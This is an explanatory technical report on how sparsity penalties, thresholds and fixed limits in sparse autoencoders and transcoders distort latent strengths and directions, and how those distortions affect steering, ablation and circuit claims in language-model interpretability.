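# How regularization in interpretability tools affects steering, ablation and circuit claims

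## What the tools compute and how their results are used

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network's outputs from the numbers inside it. Language models hold these numbers in long vectors whose individual entries rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers fit a second, simpler model to the vectors and study its parts instead. The most common such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned components. Researchers use the components to detect concepts, to change a model's behavior by adding a component (steering) or removing one (ablation), and to trace the steps of a computation (a circuit).

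Fitting such a tool involves regularization, a penalty, threshold or limit that makes training favor some solutions over others. Without it, training would not push an SAE to use only a few components at a time. But regularization also affects the numbers the tool produces, which researchers then use in their interventions.

### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then updates the vector layer by layer. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer's update as two additions:

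x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it receives. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because later layers work from the sum, researchers can intervene on a model by adding a vector to the residual stream.

Most SAE research rests on a hypothesis about what these vectors contain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that they use almost perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model represents as a direction, and superposition is the representation of more features than the space has dimensions.

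*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features are represented by three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the vector representing it has dot products of 1, −½ and −½ with the three directions. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly, so two dimensions can represent three features when only one is present at a time. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, just as it would be with no feature present. The scheme works when few features occur together, which is why researchers look for sparse decompositions.

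### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes how strongly each learned unit is active, and a decoder, which adds the active units back together:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and W, b and c are learned weights and offsets. The activation rule σ sets most entries of z to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m units is called a latent. Latent i has strength zᵢ on the current token and decoder direction dᵢ. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and there are usually many more latents than entries in x.

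Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average, over many activations, of a loss with two parts. Templeton and colleagues used this version:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the summed strengths of the active latents, and the number λ sets how much reconstruction error training trades for a smaller sum. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because, without them, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) prevents this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The formulas below adopt that convention, so zᵢ is the length of the vector that latent i contributes.

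Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but this count does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The sum of strengths does provide a gradient, but it also falls when the active latents merely become weaker, an effect called shrinkage. Other designs control the count more directly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses SAEs with a learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on the count itself, which requires approximate gradients. TopK SAEs keep the k largest values on each token and discard the rest.

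Two numbers describe the outcome of a fit. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄, the same normalization as in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the constant guess. Templeton and colleagues fitted three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35. The error term on a given token is e = x − x̂, so the reconstruction from the SAE's latents and the error term always add up to the whole activation.

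Many papers, including that of Templeton and colleagues, call the units of an SAE "features". This report calls them latents and keeps "feature" for something in the model itself, because experiments have to establish whether a given latent matches a feature. The size of a dictionary doesn't show how many features the model has. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. Shi and colleagues also point out that an SAE returns a reconstruction even when the model's features violate the method's assumptions, for instance when a feature is a curve rather than a single direction.

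### Transcoders, crosscoders and probes

Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, and researchers can substitute it for the MLP to build a replacement model.

A crosscoder describes several activation vectors with one shared set of latents, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each vector. When the vectors come from two models, researchers compare the lengths of a latent's two directions to look for concepts that only one model represents.

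A probe learns a linear formula that predicts a labeled property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from the model's activations. It yields one direction for each property that the researcher names in advance, and it does not reconstruct the activations. Training often includes a ridge penalty on the size of the probe's weights.

### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the activation while the model runs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do SAE research, uses the standard formula, in which the researcher chooses the number α:

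x′ = x + αdⱼ

The same amount goes in whether or not the latent was already active. Clamping instead sets the latent to a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen do this in steps, following Templeton and colleagues. They run the SAE and store the error term e = x − x̂. They then set zⱼ to the value α, leave the other latents as they were, decode, and add e back. The result goes on through the rest of the model. Since the other latents and the error term cancel out, the whole procedure amounts to adding one vector:

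x′ = x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. Zero-ablation clamps the latent's strength to 0. Mean-ablation clamps it to a reference value rⱼ, usually the latent's average strength over some set of texts. That average depends on both the texts and the SAE. The table gives an example of a latent with strength 6 on the current token and 1 on average.

| Intervention | Vector added to x | Example |
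|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 10 | αdⱼ | +10dⱼ |
| Clamping to α = 10 | (α − zⱼ)dⱼ | +4dⱼ |
| Zero-ablation | −zⱼdⱼ | −6dⱼ |
| Mean-ablation | (rⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ | −5dⱼ |

On a token where the latent is silent, clamping and steering coincide and zero-ablation does nothing at all.

All four formulas keep the error term. A researcher can also drop it and pass only the edited reconstruction to the rest of the model. Writing Δ for the vector in the table, the two choices are:

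error kept: x′ = x + Δ

error dropped: x′ = x̂ + Δ = x + Δ − e

Dropping the error e changes the activation even when Δ is zero. If the researcher compares the resulting output with the model's normal output, the difference combines the effect of the edit with the effect of losing e. At an FVU near 0.35, e may well be larger than the contribution of any one latent. Comparing the outputs at x̂ + Δ and x̂ isolates the effect of the edit, but only at x̂, an activation that the model did not produce by itself.

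Keeping the error is the more common choice for single-latent edits, but it can leave part of a feature in place after ablation. Suppose a feature is present with strength 8, and the matching latent has exactly the right direction but only strength 6. The missing 2 units are part of the error term unless other latents supply them. Zero-ablation removes 6 units, and the remaining 2 pass through to the later layers, where they can still have an effect. An experimenter who sees a weak effect from the ablation could easily conclude that the model hardly uses the feature.

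### What an intervention measures

In every row of the table, the direction of the edit comes from the tool. At least part of its size does too, except in steering, where the researcher picks α, often based on how strongly the latent activates on ordinary text. The response to the edit comes from the model. The result of an intervention therefore depends on both the model and the tool, and the central question is how much of that result would hold if someone refitted the tool with different settings.

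Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a formula that separates the two contributions. Let F(x) be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and let ∇F be its gradient, which records how F responds to a small change of x in any direction. For a small edit, the change in F is approximately Δ · ∇F. For zero-ablation this becomes:

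change in F ≈ −zⱼ × (dⱼ · ∇F)

If the edit keeps the error term, the SAE affects only zⱼ and dⱼ in the formula, because the gradient is a property of the model. If two SAEs have the same decoder direction dⱼ, but one assigns the latent a strength zⱼ of 6 and the other assigns it 8, the formula predicts an ablation effect one third larger for the second, even though the model is the same.

The approximation is fairly accurate for single latents. Guo and colleagues tested it on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each. Among zero-ablations that had any effect, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. It also closely predicted the effects of small steering edits. When the researchers steered at five times a latent's maximum observed strength, the real response differed from the prediction by more than half of the predicted size for most latents.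 An error in the scale of a strong steering edit can therefore change the effect in ways that aren't proportional to the error.

A large edit can have little effect. In an example that Guo and colleagues chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that uses only activations on ordinary prompts ranked one latent first for this task and another 23rd. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the other raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. The effects differed because the model was not equally sensitive to changes along the two latents' directions, and this sensitivity can't be determined from the latents' strengths.

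Fitting choices can affect steering, ablation and circuit results by changing a latent's strength, its direction, or the computation that researchers attribute to it. Strength is the simplest case, because if only the strength is wrong, the edit is the wrong size but still follows a direction the model uses.

A change of direction is harder to notice, because good reconstruction does not show which directions are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for data in which every activation is a multiple of a single vector v. If a TopK SAE can use two or more latents per token, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct these activations with zero error. In some pairs of these dictionaries, every active direction in one is nearly perpendicular to every active direction in the other.

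Regularization can change what ablating a latent does, as a small example shows. Let v and u be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the activation be 4v. One dictionary has a latent along v, with strength 4. Another has two latents, along ½v + 0.87u and ½v − 0.87u, each with strength 4. Their u parts cancel, so the sum is again 4v. Ablating the latent in the first dictionary leaves zero. Ablating the first of the two latents in the second dictionary leaves about 2v − 3.5u, which keeps half of the original content and adds a large component along u, where the activation previously had none. Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, so only the regularization can favor one over the other. An L1 penalty would favor the first, since its strengths sum to 4 rather than 8, while a limit of two active latents would allow either.

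Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that changing a feature alters the model's behavior from the claim that a method has found the model's own direction for that feature. A successful intervention, such as steering, can support the first claim without supporting the second, because a direction that only partly overlaps with the right one may also change the output in the expected way.

Researchers make claims about a latent's computation mainly with transcoders, when they describe how one latent affects another. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate the direct contribution of an earlier latent i to a later latent j as zᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ), where wⱼ is the later transcoder's row of encoder weights for latent j. The product dᵢ · wⱼ is the same for every input, which makes it attractive as a general description of a circuit. But both vectors are learned transcoder weights, so, as Shi and colleagues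 note, their product describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoders approximate the MLPs they replace. A transcoder can also approximate an MLP's outputs through different intermediate steps.

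## Estimating strength: L1 penalties, thresholds and fixed limits

A latent can have exactly the right decoder direction and still have the wrong strength. An L1 penalty causes an error of this kind, called shrinkage, and a short calculation with a single latent gives its size.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

Suppose a feature has strength g on some token and one latent has exactly the feature's direction. If the latent has strength a, the reconstruction misses g − a units, and the loss is

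loss = (g − a)² + λa

The slope of this loss with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero at

a = g − λ/2

If g is below λ/2, increasing a from zero raises the loss, so the best strength is 0. Otherwise the penalty reduces every strength by the same amount, λ/2. With λ = 1 and g = 4, a perfect reconstruction (a = 4) has a loss of 4, all from the penalty, while a = 3.5 has a lower loss of 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75.

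| True strength | Strength with λ = 1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

The first feature is four times as strong as the second, but its latent is seven times as strong.

Wright and Sharkey derived this result in early 2024, when the L1 penalty was the most common method. They divided the squared error by d, the number of entries in the activation, and called the penalty's weight c, so their formula is a = g − cd/2. They then trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. With d = 512 and c = 0.002, the formula predicts that the penalty lowers each strength by about 0.51. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations.

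That comparison somewhat overstates shrinkage. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original even when its scale is right, because it lacks whatever is in the error term. They use a different measure:

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² ÷ average of x̂ · x

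Dividing every reconstruction by γ reduces the squared error as much as any single scaling factor can. A γ of 1 means no overall bias, and shrinkage pushes γ below 1. If the three strengths in the table are equally frequent, γ is 12.5 ÷ 14.5, or about 0.86.

### How shrinkage changes an intervention

Zero-ablating the first latent in the table removes 3.5 of its feature's 4 units and leaves 0.5 in the error term. Ablating the second latent removes only half of its feature. The third latent is inactive, so ablating it changes nothing, and its feature seems to have no effect even if the model relies on it.

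When researchers set a clamping value as a multiple of the recorded strength, they multiply the error too. With a multiple of five, on a token where the latents are normally inactive, clamping adds 17.5 units (5 × 3.5) rather than 20 for the first latent, and 2.5 rather than 5 for the second. The first gets 88% of the intended increase and the second 50%, so the second concept may look harder to steer than it is.

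Shrinkage can even reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose their true activations are 4 and 1, and shrinkage reduces them to 3.5 and 0.5. Suppose also that the model's output changes by 1 for each unit of the first feature and by 5 for each unit of the second. Removing the features completely would change the output by 4 and 5, so the second matters more. Ablating the shrunken latents changes it by 3.5 and 2.5, which makes the first appear to matter more.

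Shrinkage has less effect on interventions that depend on differences between strengths. Guo and colleagues ablate a latent to its average over a task's prompts, and they size their small steering edits at a quarter of the standard deviation of its strength. If the latent is active on every prompt, the same λ/2 is missing from each strength and from the average, so it cancels. It cancels only partly if the latent is often inactive. For example, if a latent's true strength is 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, mean-ablation on an active prompt should remove 2 units, but if shrinkage lowers the 4 to 3.5, it removes only 1.75. In crosscoders, shrinkage can also make a concept that two models share look exclusive to one of them.

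### Rescaling after training

The most direct remedy is to correct the strengths of an existing SAE. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, so that the same latents stayed active, and learned one multiplier per latent without the penalty. On average across the layers of Pythia-70M, this removed 6% of the squared reconstruction error and 16% of the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) caused by replacing activations with reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

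A multiplier can't fully undo a subtraction. If a latent's estimated strengths are 3.5 and 0.5 and the true values are 4 and 1, the best single multiplier is 1.16, which gives 4.06 and 0.58. Adding a learned shift of 0.5 whenever the latent is active restores both values exactly. Neither correction recovers the feature with strength 0.4, because its latent was never active.

The formula also doesn't account for how often a latent is active. In a real dictionary, Wright and Sharkey found that weakly active latents needed larger multipliers, as the formula predicts, but that frequently active latents needed larger ones too.

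Refitting the strengths on each token separately gives a cleaner test of how much they matter. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a test in which the researchers fixed which latents were active, then searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs with an L1 penalty, as the derivation predicts, but not in TopK SAEs. The refit closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, which suggests that the L1 penalty had affected more than strength.

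Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that packs 22 known features into eight dimensions. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and changed by −0.05% in the TopK SAE. Refitting recovered 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap. Errors in strength can therefore account for nearly all of the damage in a small artificial problem, but much less of it in a language model. The directions also differed in the toy model. With about four active latents per token, the TopK dictionaries contained a close match for all 22 features, while the L1 dictionaries contained one for 77% of them.

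### Gated SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. The L1 penalty is useful for the first decision and harmful for the second. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the two in the Gated SAE, which computes two values for each latent:

gate = w · x + b₁

size = s(w · x) + b₂

The latent's strength equals its size if the gate and the size are both positive, and is zero otherwise. The gate and the size use the same encoder direction w but have separate offsets, and the size also has a scale s.

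The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values. To keep training from shrinking these toward zero, the loss includes a second reconstruction made from the gate values alone. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalized values don't influence the real decoder directions. In the single-latent example, the gate settles at g − 0.5, which is positive for strengths 4 and 1 and negative for 0.4. Since nothing penalizes the size, the latent recovers strengths 4 and 1 without shrinkage, but it still outputs 0 for the weakest feature.

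On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs. For ordinary SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as the penalty increased. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of this improvement came from removing shrinkage. They took an ordinary SAE trained on the one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a scale and a shift for each latent's strength. The resulting SAE had no shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. They concluded that the L1 penalty also worsens the encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not change. In another test, performance fell when they let the gate's reconstruction update the real decoder, which is consistent with this explanation.

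The evidence is weaker on which directions suffer most. When the researchers replaced the encoders with a stronger search algorithm and compared only the decoders, the best Gated dictionary was only slightly better than the best ordinary one. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the encoder. The Gated SAE doesn't completely isolate the encoder, since the penalized gate and the unpenalized size share the direction w. But giving them separate directions made performance slightly worse, so the sharing does not seem to do much harm.

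### JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent

Because a Gated SAE uses a shared encoder direction, it is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with a JumpReLU activation, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained the thresholds directly and replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of its strength.

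For a single latent with the right direction and true strength g, keeping it active adds λ to the loss, while switching it off adds g² in reconstruction error. The best threshold is therefore √λ. With λ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.5, the same cutoff as in the L1 example, and true strengths of 4, 1 and 0.4 are estimated as 4, 1 and 0.

A threshold still causes an all-or-nothing error, because the latent is zero whenever the feature falls below it. Suppose the feature has strength 0.6 on one token, above the threshold, and 0.4 on the next, below it. The latent's strengths are 0.6 and 0, so a modest drop in the feature looks like its disappearance. Zero-ablating the latent removes the whole feature on the first token and none of it on the second. If the feature has strength 0.4 on ten tokens in a passage, ablating its latent throughout leaves all ten occurrences in place, a total of 4 units that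 later layers can still use.

Lowering the threshold lets through more false positives, because features in superposition interfere with one another. Other features often push a latent's encoder value slightly above zero when its own feature is absent. A value of 0.4 may be a weak feature or interference, and a threshold of 0.5 removes both. An ordinary ReLU encoder can remove these false positives only by lowering its offset, which also lowers the estimated strength of features that are present. A separate threshold removes them without reducing the values above it.

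A threshold is hard to train because a small change to it usually affects neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents on a given token. Across many tokens, though, raising it slightly switches off the few latents whose values lie just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from values in a narrow window around the threshold, weighing the reconstruction error those latents prevent against the penalty for keeping them active.

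"Jumping Ahead" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs disrupted the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did, and about as little as TopK SAEs or slightly less. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

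P-annealing has the same goal. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes it as gradually replacing the L1 penalty during training with one closer to a count of active features.

### TopK and BatchTopK: fixed limits

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so training adjusts the k strengths kept on each token only to improve the reconstruction. This removes the cause of shrinkage, as the refitting tests confirm, and lets researchers choose L0 directly. But whether a latent is active in a TopK SAE depends on the other latents.

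With k = 2, consider one latent, B, on two tokens:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | A and B |
| Second token | 4 | 1 | 3 | A and C |

B's encoder value is 1 on both tokens, but on the second token C is stronger and B's strength becomes 0. An experimenter comparing the two tokens could conclude that the model stopped representing B's feature. Ablating B on the second token also has no effect, even though the feature may well be present and in use.

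In Bal's toy model, competition of this kind contributed to many latents failing to activate. Bal deliberately examined a degraded TopK SAE in which 22 features had a latent with a closely matching decoder direction. For 17 of them, that latent never activated when the feature was present. Some of these latents had almost exactly the right direction but were repeatedly outranked by others. In a well-trained SAE, the number fell to 2 of 22, so competition need not be this damaging, but a latent with a closely matching direction can still fail to activate.

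The limit can also be too high. On a token with only one feature present, a TopK SAE still has to select k − 1 other latents, which may reflect only interference. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* acknowledges that using exactly k latents on every token is probably not optimal. A badly chosen k can produce latents whose directions mix several features.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the limit by applying it to a whole batch of tokens. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values. If k = 2 and the encoder values are 4, 3 and 1 on one token and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 on another, TopK keeps two values on each token, while BatchTopK keeps 4, 3, 1 and 0.8. The first token then has three active latents and the second has one. In one trained SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

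During training, a latent's strength can therefore depend on unrelated texts in the same batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues use a fixed threshold, which they set by averaging the smallest surviving value from each of many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the same procedure. The trained BatchTopK SAE then behaves like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for the entire dictionary. Competition between latents no longer switches any of them off, but the sub-threshold error returns, and a shared threshold hides more of a usually weak feature than of a usually strong one.

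At 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on Gemma, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents.

In other cases, swapping the activation rule after training can make reconstruction worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaced TopK with a fixed threshold in finished SAEs. Reconstruction was as good as with TopK as long as the average number of active latents stayed below the k used in training, but worse above that number. Anyone reporting a latent's strength needs to state which rule produced it.

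### What disappears along with the L1 penalty

An L1 penalty distorts strengths, but it also favors one latent along a direction over several latents whose sideways parts cancel, as in the earlier example with v and u. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures the effects of dropping the penalty in models where a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along one direction.

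The researchers trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. They took the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects in one SAE and counted how many had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in another. The table gives the percentages for three of the models.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
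| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

The dominant direction accounts for 96 to 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and Pythia, but 70% in Gemma-2-9B, where the problem largely disappears. One experiment tested whether the penalty itself made the difference by adding an L1 term to a TopK SAE on GPT-2. Matches among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

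A latent that recurs in every training run isn't necessarily a feature of the model, since the same penalty could produce the same mistake each time. Still, the experiment shows that a researcher who switches from L1 to TopK to get accurate strengths may get less reproducible directions among the latents that look most important. Adding the L1 term back to TopK restores some pressure toward shrinkage.

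### Adaptive elastic net SAEs

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the L1 penalty but vary it between latents. Their loss is

loss = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ) + λ₂(z₁² + … + zₘ²)

The last term penalizes squared strengths and makes the solution more stable when several latents have similar directions. The weight wᵢ is small for latents with a high average strength and large for those with a low one. For a single latent with the right direction, the best strength is

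a = (g − λ₁w) ÷ (1 + 2λ₂)

or zero if g is below λ₁w. With the published λ₂ of 0.0001, the division changes a strength by only 0.02%, so nearly all of the remaining shrinkage comes from λ₁w.

In the published settings, w is the square root of a reference level divided by the latent's own average strength, with limits of 0.01 and 10. The reference is the mean for the most active 5% of latents. Take λ₁ = 0.5 for illustration, which makes the subtraction 0.5 when w = 1, and a feature with a true strength of 4:

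| Latent's average strength | Weight w | Resulting strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the reference | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Equal to the reference | 1 | 3.5 |
| ¼ of the reference | 2 | 3 |
| 1/100 of the reference | 10 | 0 |

The average includes tokens on which the latent is inactive, so a rare feature can get a heavy penalty even if it is strong whenever it occurs. The method therefore reduces shrinkage for common features but can increase it for rare ones. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that shrinkage vanishes in an idealized limit where the penalty on every real feature becomes negligible. They acknowledge that the bounds on w leave some shrinkage in practice, but consider it negligible.

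Their measurements suggest a larger remainder. On Pythia-70M, with about 128 active latents, the summed absolute values of the reconstruction were 0.876 times the original's for the adaptive elastic net and 0.954 times for TopK. Some of that difference may reflect poorer reconstruction, since the adaptive SAE explained 85.4% of the variance and TopK explained 90.4%. An ordinary L1 SAE lost up to about 25% of the magnitude, but it had only about 22 active latents, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

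The adaptive SAE's main benefit is that it uses more of its dictionary. On Llama 3.1 8B, again at about 128 active latents, 39% of its latents never became active, compared with 80% for TopK, but it explained only 47% of the variance, compared with TopK's 66%. The comparison of unused latents is biased toward the adaptive SAE, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without the auxiliary loss that normally revives inactive latents. With that loss and a suitable initialization, only 7% of the 16 million latents were inactive in the largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

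## Setting the number of active latents: mixed and missing directions

When a limit on active latents excludes one that should be active on a token, the reconstruction omits part of the activation. Training can recover some of the omitted part by turning the decoder directions of the remaining latents toward the missing feature. Those directions are then wrong, and unlike shrinkage, this error can't be fixed by rescaling.

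Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value for a given dictionary and model, and that below this value nearly every latent becomes a mixture of directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction quality.

### Two features and one active latent

Their proof starts with the smallest possible case, in which two features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1. The SAE has two latents and no offsets. Each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and only the latent with the larger encoder value can be active on a token. In their numerical example, 40% of tokens contain only the first feature, 40% contain both and 20% contain neither. A feature has strength 1 whenever it is present.

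The correct dictionary has one latent along f₁ and one along f₂. On tokens with both features, it can use only one latent, so it misses the other feature completely. Suppose the first latent instead points along 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂, which also has length 1. On a token with f₁ alone, its strength is 0.8 and the reconstruction is 0.64f₁ + 0.48f₂, which is worse than before. On a token with both features, its strength is 1.4 and the reconstruction is 1.12f₁ + 0.84f₂, which is nearly right.

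| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, latent along f₁ | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ only | 40% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly smaller tilt, with f₁ and f₂ in a ratio of 3 to 2, and get an error of 0.154. With either tilt, the dictionary with the correct directions has more than twice the error of the mixed one.

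This comparison keeps the second latent at f₂. If training can move that latent too, the reconstruction error in this example falls to zero, with one latent along f₁ and the other along an equal mixture of f₁ and f₂. The dictionary then has no latent for f₂ by itself.

A second theorem covers any number of features and any limit k. If latent i in the correct dictionary is tilted by a small amount ε toward feature j, the squared error falls by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths on tokens where latent i is active and the limit excludes feature j. On other tokens, the error rises by an amount proportional to ε². With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.1, the reduction is about 0.2 and the increase is at most 0.02. For a small enough tilt, the reduction is always larger than the increase, so the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, and training moves away from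 it even when it starts there.

### Editing along a mixed direction

Suppose a researcher labels the mixed latent with the first feature's name and steers with 10 units of it. The edit adds 8 units of f₁ and 6 units of f₂. A larger or smaller edit keeps the same proportions. If the model's output responds only to f₂, the steering still changes it, and the researcher wrongly credits f₁.

Ablation has a similar problem. On a token with only f₁ present, at strength 1, zero-ablation subtracts 0.64f₁ + 0.48f₂. This leaves 0.36f₁ − 0.48f₂, even though f₂ was absent before the ablation.

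Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that steering with a mixed latent can activate combinations of features that never otherwise occur in the model, such as a single token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. A latent can also contain a negative amount of a feature, and the negative direction may not correspond to any concept. They suspect that these problems explain some of the disappointing results of SAE steering, but they did not test this with steering experiments.

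### Experiments with known features

The researchers tested the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true feature directions. In one experiment, five perpendicular features were each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 = 2 recovered all five directions. With L0 = 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary drifted away from it, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. This component was negative when the first feature tended to occur without the others, and absent when the features were uncorrelated.

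The theorem doesn't predict that last result, since uncorrelated features also occur together by chance. This is probably because the theorem assumes an SAE without offsets. A real SAE's decoder offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing the feature into a latent helps only when the feature is more or less common than usual on the tokens where that latent is active.

A larger experiment used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. At L0 = 5, mixing affected every latent. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same L0 limit. A researcher using the standard test, which compares reconstruction at equal sparsity, would therefore reject the correct dictionary. At L0 = 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

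Further training corrects the errors from too high an L0 more easily than those from too low an L0. When the researchers started at L0 = 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the right features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Reporting only the final L0 therefore omits the earlier values, which also affect the learned directions.

### Choosing L0 for a language model

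In a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more similar. The measure is

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Two latents along perpendicular features f₁ and f₂ have a cosine similarity of 0. If both also contain a third feature g, as in 0.8f₁ + 0.6g and 0.8f₂ + 0.6g, the similarity rises to 0.36. In the artificial data with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

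To apply the method, a researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and plots c_dec against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with BatchTopK SAEs of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. As L0 fell, c_dec stayed fairly flat or declined, then rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. They also tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which predict a labeled property of the text from a few latents, and performance peaked near an L0 of 200. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

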